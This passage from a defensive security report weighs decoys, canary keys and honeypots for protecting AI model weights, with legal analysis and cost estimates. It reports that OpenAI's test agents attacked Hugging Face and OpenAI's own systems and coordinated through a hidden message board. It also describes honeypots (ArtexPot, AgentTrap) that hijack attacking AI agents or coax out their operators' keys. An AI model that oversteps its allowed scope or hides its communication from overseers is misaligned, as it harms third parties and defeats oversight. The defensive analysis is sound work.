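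Sophos' *Pacific Rim Timeline 2018-2024* adds that the monitoring uncovered an unfinished bootkit, malware that starts before a computer's operating system. Sophos developed a way to detect it but never saw anyone use the bootkit. This success is harder to judge because the attackers may have dropped the bootkit for their own reasons.

The attackers also learned from the contest. In spring 2020 Sophos took over the internet domains that controlled their first malware, and Dutch police seized the main server. By June the attackers had switched to a small tool that waited for commands and needed no central server. They later tampered with the system that sent information to Sophos. Risky Business' *Sophos' Five-Year-Long Cyber Knife Fight With Chinese APTs* describes them as becoming more targeted and stealthier. Intelligence about how an intruder works can go out of date as soon as the defender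 uses it.

Nearly everything known about the monitoring software comes from Sophos. Sophos's timeline cites some outside support for the wider story. France's cybersecurity agency attributed a related attack to a Chinese group, and the security company Volexity found overlapping tools at an organisation that helps Tibetan exiles. Neither confirms what Sophos saw on the devices in Chengdu.

Sophos's methods were controversial. Heise's *Sophos and the broken vow*, an opinion piece, objects that Sophos could collect any file without giving the device's owner a chance to notice. Lawfare suggests that part of the reaction came from Sophos's frankness in calling the software a "kernel implant" where other companies might have written "enhanced telemetry". The Stack's *The hacking back hullabaloo* discusses whether such monitoring counts as hacking back. The practical danger is misidentifying a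 device. Sophos was highly confident in its choice of devices, but a mistake would have meant secretly copying an innocent customer's files.

Sophos and Dragos could both wait for the attackers' next command without risking their own secrets. Sophos was watching the attackers' own test equipment rather than an intruder inside its own network. Dragos risked little when thieves used the canary keys it had planted in AI prompts, because the keys opened only empty cloud accounts.

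### When watching is safer than evicting

The strongest argument for watching an intruder who threatens a checkpoint is Stoll's, that a hasty eviction may leave a way back in. A simple calculation shows how far it goes. Let

- w be the chance that the intruder steals the checkpoint while the developer watches,
- e be the chance that they return and steal it after an immediate eviction, and
- k be the chance that they return and steal it after a later eviction, when the developer knows more about their ways in.

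Watching makes theft less likely if

w + (1 − w) × k < e

Suppose evicting an intruder immediately leaves a 20% chance of a later theft, and watching first would cut this to 5%. Watching is then safer only if the chance of losing the checkpoint in the meantime is below about 16%. If watching would reveal nothing about other ways in, the chance of a later theft would be the same either way, so watching couldn't reduce the risk.

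These numbers are invented, and a team would have to guess its own during an incident. The formula also leaves out other benefits of watching, such as identifying the intruder or warning other companies. But for a checkpoint worth $100 million, each extra percentage point of risk adds $1 million to the expected loss, so those benefits would have to be very large to justify watching.

The developer can also reduce w. If it cuts off the intruder's access to every copy of the weights before it starts watching, w falls close to zero, and even a small gain in knowledge may justify watching. The developer should therefore protect the weights first and then consider how long to watch.

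It can make that decision by answering five questions, preferably before any incident:

1. What can the intruder reach? The answer has to cover backups, disk snapshots and training jobs as well as the main storage. If the team doesn't know, it should assume that the intruder can reach the weights.
2. Has anybody tested the containment? A colleague should have tried to break out of the decoy environment recently, and the team should have checked that outgoing traffic stops when a control fails.
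3. What does the team want to learn, and what will it do with the answer? "Which other accounts has the intruder stolen?" is a good question, because the team can then close them. General curiosity isn't enough.
4. Who may end it? Any engineer on duty should be able to stop the operation alone, while extending it should take two people. A mistaken stop loses some intelligence, but a mistaken extension could lose the weights.
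5. Does the next step need powers that the developer lacks, such as seizing a server or forcing a telephone company to reveal a customer's name? If so, it's time to involve the police or an intelligence service.

A bad answer to either of the first two questions should rule out watching, however interesting the intruder is. The third also needs a deadline, because without one a team can keep watching in the hope that the next day's logs will be useful.

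### Steps 2 and 4 of the invented theft

The right decision at each step depends mostly on what else the intruder can reach at that moment.

| Situation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: the false key raises an alert, and the stolen session is still live | Evict from the real systems | The intruder may find a real key next |
| Step 2: the developer has revoked the session, but the false key still opens an empty account | Watch for a fixed time | Nothing real is within reach |
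| Step 4: the intruder is copying the real checkpoint | Cut the connection and evict | Every minute of watching gives away part of the model |
| Step 4: the intruder is copying a decoy stored beside the real checkpoint | Evict | The real file may be next |
| Step 4: the intruder is copying a decoy in an isolated account | Watch the transfer | The file is worthless, and the transfer may reveal where it is going |

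The one-page plan, which ends the operation as soon as somebody tries the false key, is the right default for a small team. A developer that also wants intelligence on the intruder could make the false key open an empty account with full logging. The intruder's copy of that key would still work after the developer cancels the researcher's session. Losing the session may not seem suspicious, because sessions expire anyway.

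This arrangement lets the developer evict the intruder without ending the watch. The developer still has to limit what the account can do, as the attacks from Cheswick's Jail showed, and should close the account if it can't staff the watch.

An attacker's speed is another reason to cut off the real systems first. In Ghifiardi's experiment, an AI agent read a working key and exported the records in about a minute. A similar agent could reach step 4 while the team was still discussing the first alert.

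The team gains little by watching an intruder copy a real checkpoint out of the network. The most useful thing it could learn is the destination, which the network logs should show as soon as the transfer starts. The team should save those logs and cut off the intruder's access to the weights before looking for other ways the intruder could get in.

Watching is better than evicting when the intruder is copying an isolated decoy checkpoint. Stoll's false memos kept Hess connected for over an hour, and a full-size decoy could keep a transfer going for several hours. Investigators could use that time to find out who rents the receiving server, although a skilled intruder would probably send the file through several machines in different countries.

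### When the police take over

Investigators have legal powers that a company doesn't. Stoll needed a court order to trace calls in the United States, and cooperation from the German authorities to trace them further. Sophos asked the Netherlands' cybersecurity centre to help it seize the server behind the first attack, and police had a warrant two days later.

Help may come much more slowly if nobody has arranged it beforehand. Stoll found that agencies recognised that the break-ins were serious, but none was clearly responsible for dealing with them. He got further by showing people his detailed logbook, which they could use to persuade their colleagues. An AI developer should therefore know whom to call and keep records that an outsider can follow. It should call at once if an intruder has copied any real weights or appears to work for a state.

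The police may want the intruder to stay connected so that they can complete a trace. The developer's legal duties while watching depend on the country, but the developer can use the same technical response everywhere, offering the investigators the decoy account and keeping the real checkpoint out of the intruder's reach.

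## What does the law allow a defender to do with decoys?

In the United States, a developer may plant decoys on its own systems and, within limits, record what an intruder does there. The developer may not break into the thief's machine, even to delete its own stolen weights. The law is least certain about files that report the address of whoever opens them, because no American court seems to have decided such a case.

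In the table, "settled" means the wording of a statute leaves little doubt, "guidance" means an official view that courts don't have to follow, and "untested" means lawyers can only offer opinions.

| What the defender does | Position in the United States | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a decoy on its own systems | Lawful | Settled |
| Records an intruder there | Lawful if an exception to the wiretap law applies | Exceptions settled, their limits less so |
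| Plants a file that reports an address when opened | Probably lawful if it does nothing else | Untested |
| Plants a file that runs further code on the thief's machine | Probably a crime | Guidance against it, few or no cases |
| Enters that machine to recover or delete data | A crime without government authority | Settled, and guidance agrees |

### Planting decoys and recording intruders

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging one by sending it code. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. The CFAA doesn't prohibit a company from putting a false key or a decoy checkpoint in its own storage, because the company doesn't need anyone else's permission to do so.

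Recording an intruder can violate the federal wiretap law, which bans intercepting the contents of electronic communications. Those contents can include the intruder's commands. The law has three relevant exceptions.

The provider exception lets a company that runs a communications service monitor it to protect its own rights or property. A developer that runs its staff's email and network would normally qualify. Courts expect the monitoring to be connected to the threat, so recording an intruder to find out which accounts they have stolen fits the exception better than watching them for months out of curiosity.

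The trespasser exception applies only to investigators and people working under their direction, who need the owner's permission and may collect only the trespasser's communications. Anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access to the computer is not a trespasser, so a researcher who misuses a colleague's session would probably not count as one.

The last exception allows a party to a communication to record it. An intruder who types commands into a honeypot is arguably communicating with its owner. The argument is much weaker if the intruder uses the honeypot to exchange messages with someone else.

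In the invented theft, the alert from a canary key carries little of this risk, because the developer doesn't need to capture anyone's messages to get it.

### A law due to expire on 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) gives companies a simpler legal basis for both activities. It lets a private company monitor its own systems for security purposes and operate "defensive measures" on them, regardless of other laws. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a security threat. The definition excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to someone else's system or data, unless the owner has consented.

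A honeypot easily fits this definition, but deleting files from a thief's server does not. The Act protects against lawsuits over monitoring and sharing information but not over defensive measures, so someone harmed by a badly run honeypot could still sue.

Congress has renewed this law only for short periods since its original ten years ran out on 30 September 2025. The law lapsed for about six weeks before Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A further extension, signed on 3 February, applied retroactively and ran to the end of September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

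If the Act lapses again, decoys will still be lawful, but a developer would have to rely on the wiretap exceptions to record intruders. Its lawyers should therefore make sure now that at least one of those exceptions applies. The Act will continue to cover anything a company did under it before the lapse.

### Files that report an address

A beaconing file is harder to classify because it acts on somebody else's computer. The CFAA doesn't define "access", and a simple beacon is arguably lawful because the defender hasn't accessed anything. The thief took the file and opened it, which revealed only what any visit to a website reveals. Companies use much the same method when they put invisible images in marketing emails to learn when people open them.

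The argument against decoy files that send information back is that the computer's owner never agreed to let them send anything. In 2015 the FBI took over a child-abuse website and, with a warrant, sent its visitors' computers code that reported their internet addresses and other details. Federal appeals courts treated this as a search because the code took information from the suspects' own machines. These cases are only an analogy, since the constitutional rule they applied binds the government and not private companies, but they make it harder to argue that such code never enters the other computer.

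The legal risk depends largely on how the beacon works. A document that causes the reader's software to fetch an image uses an ordinary feature of that software. NVIDIA's canary model runs added Python code when somebody loads it, which is riskier even though the code only looks up a name. A beacon that also collected usernames or a list of files would be much harder to defend.

CISA 2015 doesn't settle whether a company may put a beacon in a decoy file. A beacon that reports only an address probably causes no substantial harm, so the exclusions may not apply. But the Act authorises measures applied to the company's own systems, and a beacon works only after the file has reached a different system.

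The address a beacon reports may also belong to an innocent person, such as the owner of a server the thief hijacked or a journalist who received a copy of the file. A developer that uses beacons should therefore take legal advice first and design them to send back as little data as possible. It should treat the address as a lead for investigators, and shouldn't accuse the registered owner on that evidence alone.

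### What the unpassed bills would have allowed

Members of Congress twice tried to answer the question with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. Neither bill became law. They would have exempted beacons from the CFAA if

- the code started on the defender's computer and an unauthorised user copied or removed it,
- it returned information about location or identity in response to an intrusion, and
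- it didn't destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or deliberately create a back door.

NVIDIA's canary model would probably have met these conditions.

The bills offered weaker protection for more intrusive acts, such as entering an attacker's computer to identify them or stop an attack. The defender would have had to notify the FBI first, and would then have had a defence against criminal charges but not against a lawsuit. Destroying other people's data would have remained illegal, though the wording could be read as allowing a victim to delete its own data.

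The bills show that some legislators thought defenders needed more certainty. They don't show that beacons are illegal, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm what is already allowed. Nor does the bills' failure make beacons illegal, since most bills fail for lack of time or interest. A developer can't rely on the exemption because it never passed. Even if it had, it would have changed only American federal law, so a beacon that activated in Germany would still have come under German law.

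### ArtexPot and files that run further code

ArtexPot, a set of honeypots aimed at the AI attack framework ARTEX, is a good test case for the next step up. The security company NebuSec published it on 28 November and describes it on the code's page, *ArtexPot*, as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back".

*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes how NebuSec's honeypots work, based on NebuSec's own write-up. Each honeypot offers the ARTEX agent something useful, such as a backup or a helper program for obtaining credentials. When the agent uses the item normally, it runs NebuSec's code. NebuSec tested six honeypots against unmodified copies of ARTEX, using two models and three runs for each combination. The code ran in 33 of the 36 runs, in one case after 27 seconds. NebuSec used lessons from those runs to design a seventh honeypot, which worked in all eight of its test runs.

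The result matters legally because NebuSec's code ran with full control in the container where ARTEX kept the operator's AI key, database passwords and signing key. A container is a closed-off part of the machine for running software, and The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) notes that NebuSec didn't show a way out of it into the rest of the machine. The article also notes that NebuSec chose the scenarios, so 33 out of 36 isn't a success rate against real attackers.

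The laboratory runs broke no law on access, because NebuSec was attacking its own copies. A company that used the same honeypots against a real intruder would be in a much weaker legal position. It could argue that the operator had told the agent to download and run whatever it found, but an operator who lets an agent use tools hasn't knowingly let the target take over the container. If the company's code then read the operator's keys, it would have obtained information from another person's computer without permission, which is close to the core of what the CFAA prohibits. CISA 2015 wouldn't protect the company, since it excludes measures that provide unauthorised access.

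The operator may not be a criminal either. ARTEX is a security testing tool, so the container could belong to a consultant the company hired. It could also belong to a business whose server the attacker had hijacked.

NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions, and it designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and disconnect. This design reduces the harm and probably the risk of prosecution, but the honeypot still runs code on a stranger's machine. *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* (葉, 2026) reports that Guy Amir, head of Vision Security, also warned that hijacking an attacker's machine could lead to legal disputes in some countries.

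A developer can get most of the defensive benefit from similar decoys without the extra code. An agent that downloads a false backup has revealed itself, and the developer can cut off its session. Text that makes an attacking model refuse to continue is also safer than the extra code because the model only reads it, although no court seems to have considered such text. AgentTrap's attempts to persuade agents to hand over their operators' keys fall somewhere between such text and the extra code in legal risk. Even if asking for a key is lawful, using it to log in to the operator's account would be unauthorised access.

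Sophos's monitoring of attackers' firewalls is a weak precedent for AI developers, because Sophos made the software on those devices and was already sending updates to them. An AI developer has no such relationship with a thief's machine.

### Entering the thief's machine

The CFAA has no exception for self-defence or for recovering stolen property. In 2018, the Justice Department advised victims of cyber incidents not to access or damage another system that seems to be involved in an attack, whatever their motive. It warned that doing so is probably illegal and that attackers often work through other victims' computers. Under a 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this is unlikely to help a defender who is chasing a thief rather than studying a flaw.

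The change in American policy in August 2026 gave ordinary companies no right to hack back. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, creates a programme in which vetted American companies can help to spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' systems. Two programme directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. The government can require a company to put up at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Companies outside the programme can share information about threats but can't act under the programme's authority.

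The presidential memorandum's legal basis is an existing exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the memorandum's wording to that exception. It also notes that the memorandum doesn't make clear whether companies would carry out operations themselves or only support government staff.

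The programme covers criminal groups, but not those that are part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction. A group is presumed independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The programme would therefore exclude a foreign intelligence service that stole a checkpoint, but might cover a criminal gang that sometimes sold to such a service. The government could in principle approve deleting a file that a gang had stolen, since the permitted operations include destroying data, but nobody could be sure that it was the only copy.

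The operating procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still preparing to appoint leaders and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey doubts in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives at the most capable firms will accept such poorly defined risks.

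A developer that knows where its stolen weights are has the more conventional option of going to court. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can in extraordinary circumstances order officers to seize property without warning the other side, to stop a trade secret from spreading. This helps only if the property is within the court's reach.

### Britain and the European Union

A defender in Britain or the European Union has to comply with laws on access to computers, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and with data protection law, which covers information about people.

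| What the defender does | Computer Misuse Act | Data protection law in Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a decoy on its own systems | No offence | Little effect if the decoy contains no real people's data |
| Records an intruder there | No offence | Needs a lawful reason, and limits on what the defender keeps |
| Plants a file that reports an address | Untested | The address may be personal data |
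| Plants a file that runs further code | Probably an offence | Copying somebody's files would be very hard to justify |
| Enters the thief's machine | An offence | The same difficulty |

The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good motives. It makes unauthorised access an offence even if nothing is damaged, and it can apply when the defender is abroad but the computer is in Britain. A separate interception law generally allows whoever controls a private network to monitor it.

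In December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. That would help someone who tests a stranger's website in good faith. It might not cover a company that plants a beacon to identify a thief, and it is even less likely to cover one that enters the thief's server. Parliament may have changed the law since, so a British developer would need to check.

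European data protection law can allow decoys. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises network security as a legitimate interest, provided that the company collects only what is necessary and proportionate. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a changing internet address can be personal data if the website operator has legal means of identifying the user, such as with the authorities' help after a cyberattack. A developer may therefore log an intruder's address, but should decide in advance who can see it and when to delete it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by removing the need to weigh the company's interests against the individual's when the processing is necessary to detect or prevent crime.

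None of this makes hacking back lawful in Europe. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) describes private hacking back as unacceptable from France's point of view. Companies that join the American programme could therefore face trouble if a target's server is in France.

### Decoys that catch employees

Employees may touch a decoy by accident, so an employer has to consider them as well as thieves. American federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor their own systems, especially if staff have agreed to it. Some states add requirements. New York, for example, requires private employers who monitor email or internet use to notify new employees in writing.

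European law sets stricter conditions on monitoring employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts should consider whether an employee knew about the monitoring beforehand, how far it went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Decoys do fairly well on the last two points because they record only people who touch them. Britain's data protection regulator advises that covert monitoring is justified only in exceptional circumstances. In Germany, the works council usually has a say over technology that can monitor staff.

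A company can address much of this concern by giving general notice that it uses decoys, without revealing where they are. The content of the bait can also create legal risk. For example, an American employer that planted false files about a union campaign to see who opened them could be accused of illegally spying on union activity.

### When an intruder uses the honeypot against others

A honeypot's owner doesn't commit the intruder's crimes, but may have to pay for the damage the intruder causes. The most likely claim in the United States is negligence, meaning the owner failed to take reasonable care and somebody suffered foreseeable harm. No well-known case has tested such a claim against a honeypot's owner.

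The owner's position gets worse once they know what an intruder is doing. Some of the sites attacked from Cheswick's Jail asked him to leave it open. Today a company in his position would be wise to get such a request in writing, though it would still lack the other sites' permission. Limits on outgoing traffic, a person on watch and a written rule for when to stop would help to show reasonable care. A cloud provider may also suspend the account under its own terms, whatever the courts would decide. If an intruder stores child-abuse images on the honeypot, the company should stop the operation and call the police at once, because knowingly keeping such images can be a crime.

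### Why a private decoy is not entrapment

Some companies worry that a thief caught by a decoy could go free by claiming entrapment. In American law, entrapment is a defence for someone whom the government persuaded to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit, so it doesn't apply when a company acting for itself sets the decoy. Leaving a false key in a file also gives the intruder only an opportunity to commit a crime, and courts have long held that this isn't enough for entrapment.

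The result is similar in English law, where entrapment isn't a defence but a judge can stop a prosecution if the state's agents behaved so badly that a trial would be unfair. That power is aimed mainly at the police.

Entrapment can become an issue if the police direct the operation, because the company may then count as the government's agent. If investigators asked the company to write to a hesitant employee and repeatedly offer money for the weights, the employee could at least argue entrapment. An intruder who used a stolen session to get into the storage and copied a decoy checkpoint that nobody had mentioned to them would have very little basis for that argument.

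## Should AI developers spend part of their security budget on deception?

AI developers should spend a small part of their security budget on deception. Canary credentials are cheap enough for almost any developer that has someone to answer the alerts. Developers should add decoy checkpoints and servers after they have limited who can read the weights and how much data can leave. Few can justify full adversary engagement. The main uncertainty is how many thefts decoys would stop that other controls would miss.

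### What developers and their advisers recommend

Anthropic uses decoys but has published little about them. In May 2025, it described some of the more than 100 controls it had added to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of requirements for protecting weights against most thieves. It mentioned honeypots in one sentence, as an aid to identifying threats, and listed "deception technology" in a table. It wrote far more about limiting outbound data and requiring a second person to approve access to weights. The standard doesn't cover state-sponsored groups that specifically target Anthropic, so Anthropic wasn't claiming that its controls, including honeypots, would stop them.

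OpenAI recommended deception after AI agents it was testing attacked other organisations in July 2026. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI discussed the attacks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and advised defenders to invest in honeytokens and other deception, so that an attacking agent can't be sure whether a credential will work or raise an alert. According to Tracebit's quotation from the talk, this uncertainty "ultimately slows down an attacker".

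Besides deception, Dalton recommended having AI agents write security fixes, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). He also said that dividing up networks and limiting privileges "remain as vital here as they do ever" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). His advice on deception is a reasonable expert judgement, but it isn't evidence that decoys had caught anything at OpenAI.

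The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is more enthusiastic. Its summary of a paper on the Hugging Face breach recommends using deception "liberally", including fake identities, credentials and computing clusters. One reason is that the agents' early probing looked like a series of minor events, none serious enough to escalate. Contact with a decoy would be harder to dismiss. The other reason, that agents can't easily tell real credentials from false ones, is too general, since Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 of Roh and colleagues' test runs.

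SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* emphasises more basic measures. Once the agents could run code, they relied heavily on exposed service credentials, so it recommends fewer privileges, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of programs' accounts.

RAND includes decoys in its benchmarks from SL3 upwards. At SL3 it asks for "placement of effective honeypots", such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access. At SL4 it wants high-quality honeypots under heavy monitoring. But RAND notes that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective". It gives no reasons or numbers for this, so it's hard to know how seriously to take it.

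*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes no decoys among its draft controls for stopping the most capable states. The omission isn't necessarily a rejection, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. Its final barrier against theft is a physical limit on outbound bandwidth, which works even if nobody detects the intruder.

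### The case for and against

Honeytokens are cheap because an engineer can create a canary key in a few hours and it needs almost no computing. Having staff ready to answer its alerts at any hour costs much more, but RAND already expects a developer at SL2 to have qualified staff on call at all times, so the developer would be paying for them anyway.

Decoys also produce few false alarms, which helps most when investigators have too many logs to read. After the July attacks, OpenAI had more than seven billion logs to examine, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). An alert from a planted key could have shown investigators where to start. However, secret scanners and the company's own AI agents can also trigger decoys, causing more false alarms.

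A decoy can give a warning even after other controls have failed. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, then collected credentials to reach more systems. A planted credential can raise an alert at that stage, regardless of how the intruder got in. But the agents also shared discoveries on a hidden message board. Attackers who do the same could warn each other about planted credentials, so a decoy that fools one may not fool the next.

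The main argument against decoys is that they don't prevent theft by themselves. A decoy's alert can trigger an automatic response, but this helps only if the theft is slow enough to interrupt.

Decoys can also create false confidence, since months without an alert don't show that nobody broke in. A developer can limit this risk by not counting decoys toward the "independent security layers" that RAND's security levels require (two for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5). Each layer should keep the weights secure even if all the others fail, which a decoy can't do.

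Deception also takes skilled people and money from other work. The same engineers could instead restrict access to the weights, limit outbound data, or build the check on model outputs that Rinberg and colleagues propose. Planting a few canary keys would barely delay that work, but full engagement would delay it a lot.

### Three purchases and their costs

The following rough estimates assume that a security engineer costs $400,000 a year, or about $1,600 per working day. A developer should replace these estimates with its own.

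| Purchase | What it includes | Staff | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeytokens | 50 canary keys, alerts and regular tests | 30 working days | $50,000 |
| Decoy checkpoints and systems | Ten full-size decoy checkpoints and several false servers inside the network | Half of one engineer's time | $250,000 |
| Full engagement | An isolated environment, a watch day and night, analysis and legal advice | Six people | $3 million |

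Staff account for most of the cost in every row. Storing ten decoy checkpoints of 2 terabytes each would cost about $5,500 a year, but keeping them believable could take an engineer months.

Full engagement is expensive because an intruder may arrive at any hour. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees. RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5% of all staff if that is more, and about 100 people at SL4. An engagement team of six would be a quarter of the smallest SL3 team and about 6% of the SL4 team.

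### A break-even test

A developer can compare these costs with the expected benefit:

yearly benefit = chance of a serious attempt × added chance that decoys stop it × loss from a theft

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious theft attempt each year, a theft would cost $1 billion, and decoys raise the chance of stopping an attempt by 10 percentage points. That increase counts only attempts that would have succeeded without the decoys. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $5 million a year. If decoys raise the chance by only 1 percentage point, the benefit is $500,000 a year.

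| Purchase | Yearly cost | Added chance needed to break even | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeytokens | $50,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Decoy checkpoints and systems | $250,000 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Full engagement | $3 million | 6% | No | Yes |

Each purchase must add enough protection beyond the earlier ones to justify its cost. If honeytokens already stop most of the thefts that any decoy could stop, decoy checkpoints may not add another 0.5 percentage points.

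The added chance is hard to estimate because it combines three other uncertain figures:

added chance = chance that other controls fail × chance that the intruder then triggers a decoy × chance that the response is in time

An optimist might choose 50%, 40% and 50%, which gives 10%. A pessimist might choose 20%, 20% and 25%, which gives 1%. None of these numbers is absurd, but the resulting benefits differ tenfold. The published trials don't settle the question, since most compared decoys against no extra defence and none used real model weights.

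The other inputs are uncertain too. A theft leaves the developer with its copy of the weights, so the loss consists of the developer's lost lead over competitors and whatever harm the thief does. Much of that harm would fall on other people, and a company that ignored it would estimate a much smaller loss than a company that counted it.

But the chance of an attempt and the size of the loss are the same for every measure against weight theft, so they don't affect which measure is the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose $250,000 could buy either decoy systems that add 1% to the chance of stopping a theft or outbound limits that add 4%. The limits are four times as valuable whether a theft would cost $100 million or $10 billion. The choice depends on the added chance, which is the figure with the least evidence.

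### What to buy first

RAND generally recommends getting the controls at one security level working well before paying for the next. For a developer protecting weights, a sensible order is:

1. Find every copy of the weights and keep them in a few controlled places. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other controls.
2. Let fewer people and programs read them, and require a second person's approval. Anthropic's system also asks for a physical security key and a reason, and the permission expires automatically.
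3. Remove long-lived keys from files and code.
4. Make sure somebody can revoke a session at any hour.
5. Limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Developers can add canary keys as soon as the fourth item is working, because the keys take little time to set up. Decoy checkpoints should wait until the fifth is working, since an alert is much more useful when the theft will take days.

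Outbound limits have critics as well. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit on total output, for example 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 2-terabyte checkpoint, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. A busy serving cluster that sends customers 4 megabytes a second would use up the year's allowance in seven hours. The limit is therefore more realistic for storage and training than for a public service, where something like Rinberg and colleagues' check would have to provide more of the protection.

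RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would harm legitimate use. But the benefit of a limit is easier to calculate than that of a decoy, because it depends on the size of the file and not on whether an intruder is fooled.

The right purchase also depends on the attacker:

| Attacker level | Honeytokens | Decoy checkpoints and systems | Full engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
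| OC1, amateurs | Yes, after the basic controls | No | No |
| OC2, professional opportunists | Yes | Usually not | No |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Yes | Yes, mainly against outsiders | Rarely |
| OC4, leading state-sponsored groups | Yes, if the keys don't reveal who issued them | Yes, if realistic and closely watched | Perhaps, in an isolated account |
| OC5, the most capable states | Yes, but without relying on them | Yes, but without relying on them | Only with government help |

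Honeytokens come earlier here than honeypots do in RAND's recommendations, because opportunists are the attackers most likely to try every key they find, and a canary key takes much less work than a convincing fake server. A developer should assume that decoys will fail against OC5 attackers, so additional money is better spent on isolating the weights.

### Measuring the return with a red team

A developer can estimate the added chance for its own network by including decoys in exercises it already needs. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside red team that can use employees' credentials. At SL4 it also wants people to try to get information out, starting from the server that stores the weights. The exercise could work like this:

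1. Put a worthless 2-terabyte file in place of the checkpoint, and give the testers a stolen session but no information about the decoys.
2. Send decoy alerts only to a referee, who records the time. All other alarms go to the usual staff.
3. Let each attempt continue until the other controls stop it or the whole file gets out.
4. Count the attempts in which the file got out but the decoy alert came early enough for staff to have stopped it. Separate drills can show how quickly they respond.

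Suppose the testers make 40 attempts and the referee counts six that only the decoys would have stopped. The decoys would add 15 percentage points to the chance of stopping a theft, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 30 points. At the low end, they would still be worth $3 million a year under the earlier assumptions, easily enough to pay for honeytokens and decoy checkpoints. However, the result would apply only to thefts that begin with a stolen session and are carried out by intruders who behave like the testers.

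Even 40 attempts could help to distinguish the optimist's 10% from the pessimist's 1%. The chance of counting no such attempts among the 40 would be 1.5% if the true figure were 10%, and 67% if it were 1%. AI agents could make hundreds of attempts at lower cost, although their results might not apply to human thieves.

The referee's count leaves out thefts that fail because decoys wasted the intruder's time. To measure those, the developer needs to run some attempts without decoys, much as Tracebit did when it gave AI agents the same cloud environment with and without its additional traps.

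Average times can mislead in such a comparison. Tracebit's average time to the first objective excludes runs that never reached an objective, which in one test were six of a model's ten. A trap that stopped the slowest attackers could therefore make the average attacker look faster. Developers protecting weights should mainly measure the share of all attempts in which the file gets out.
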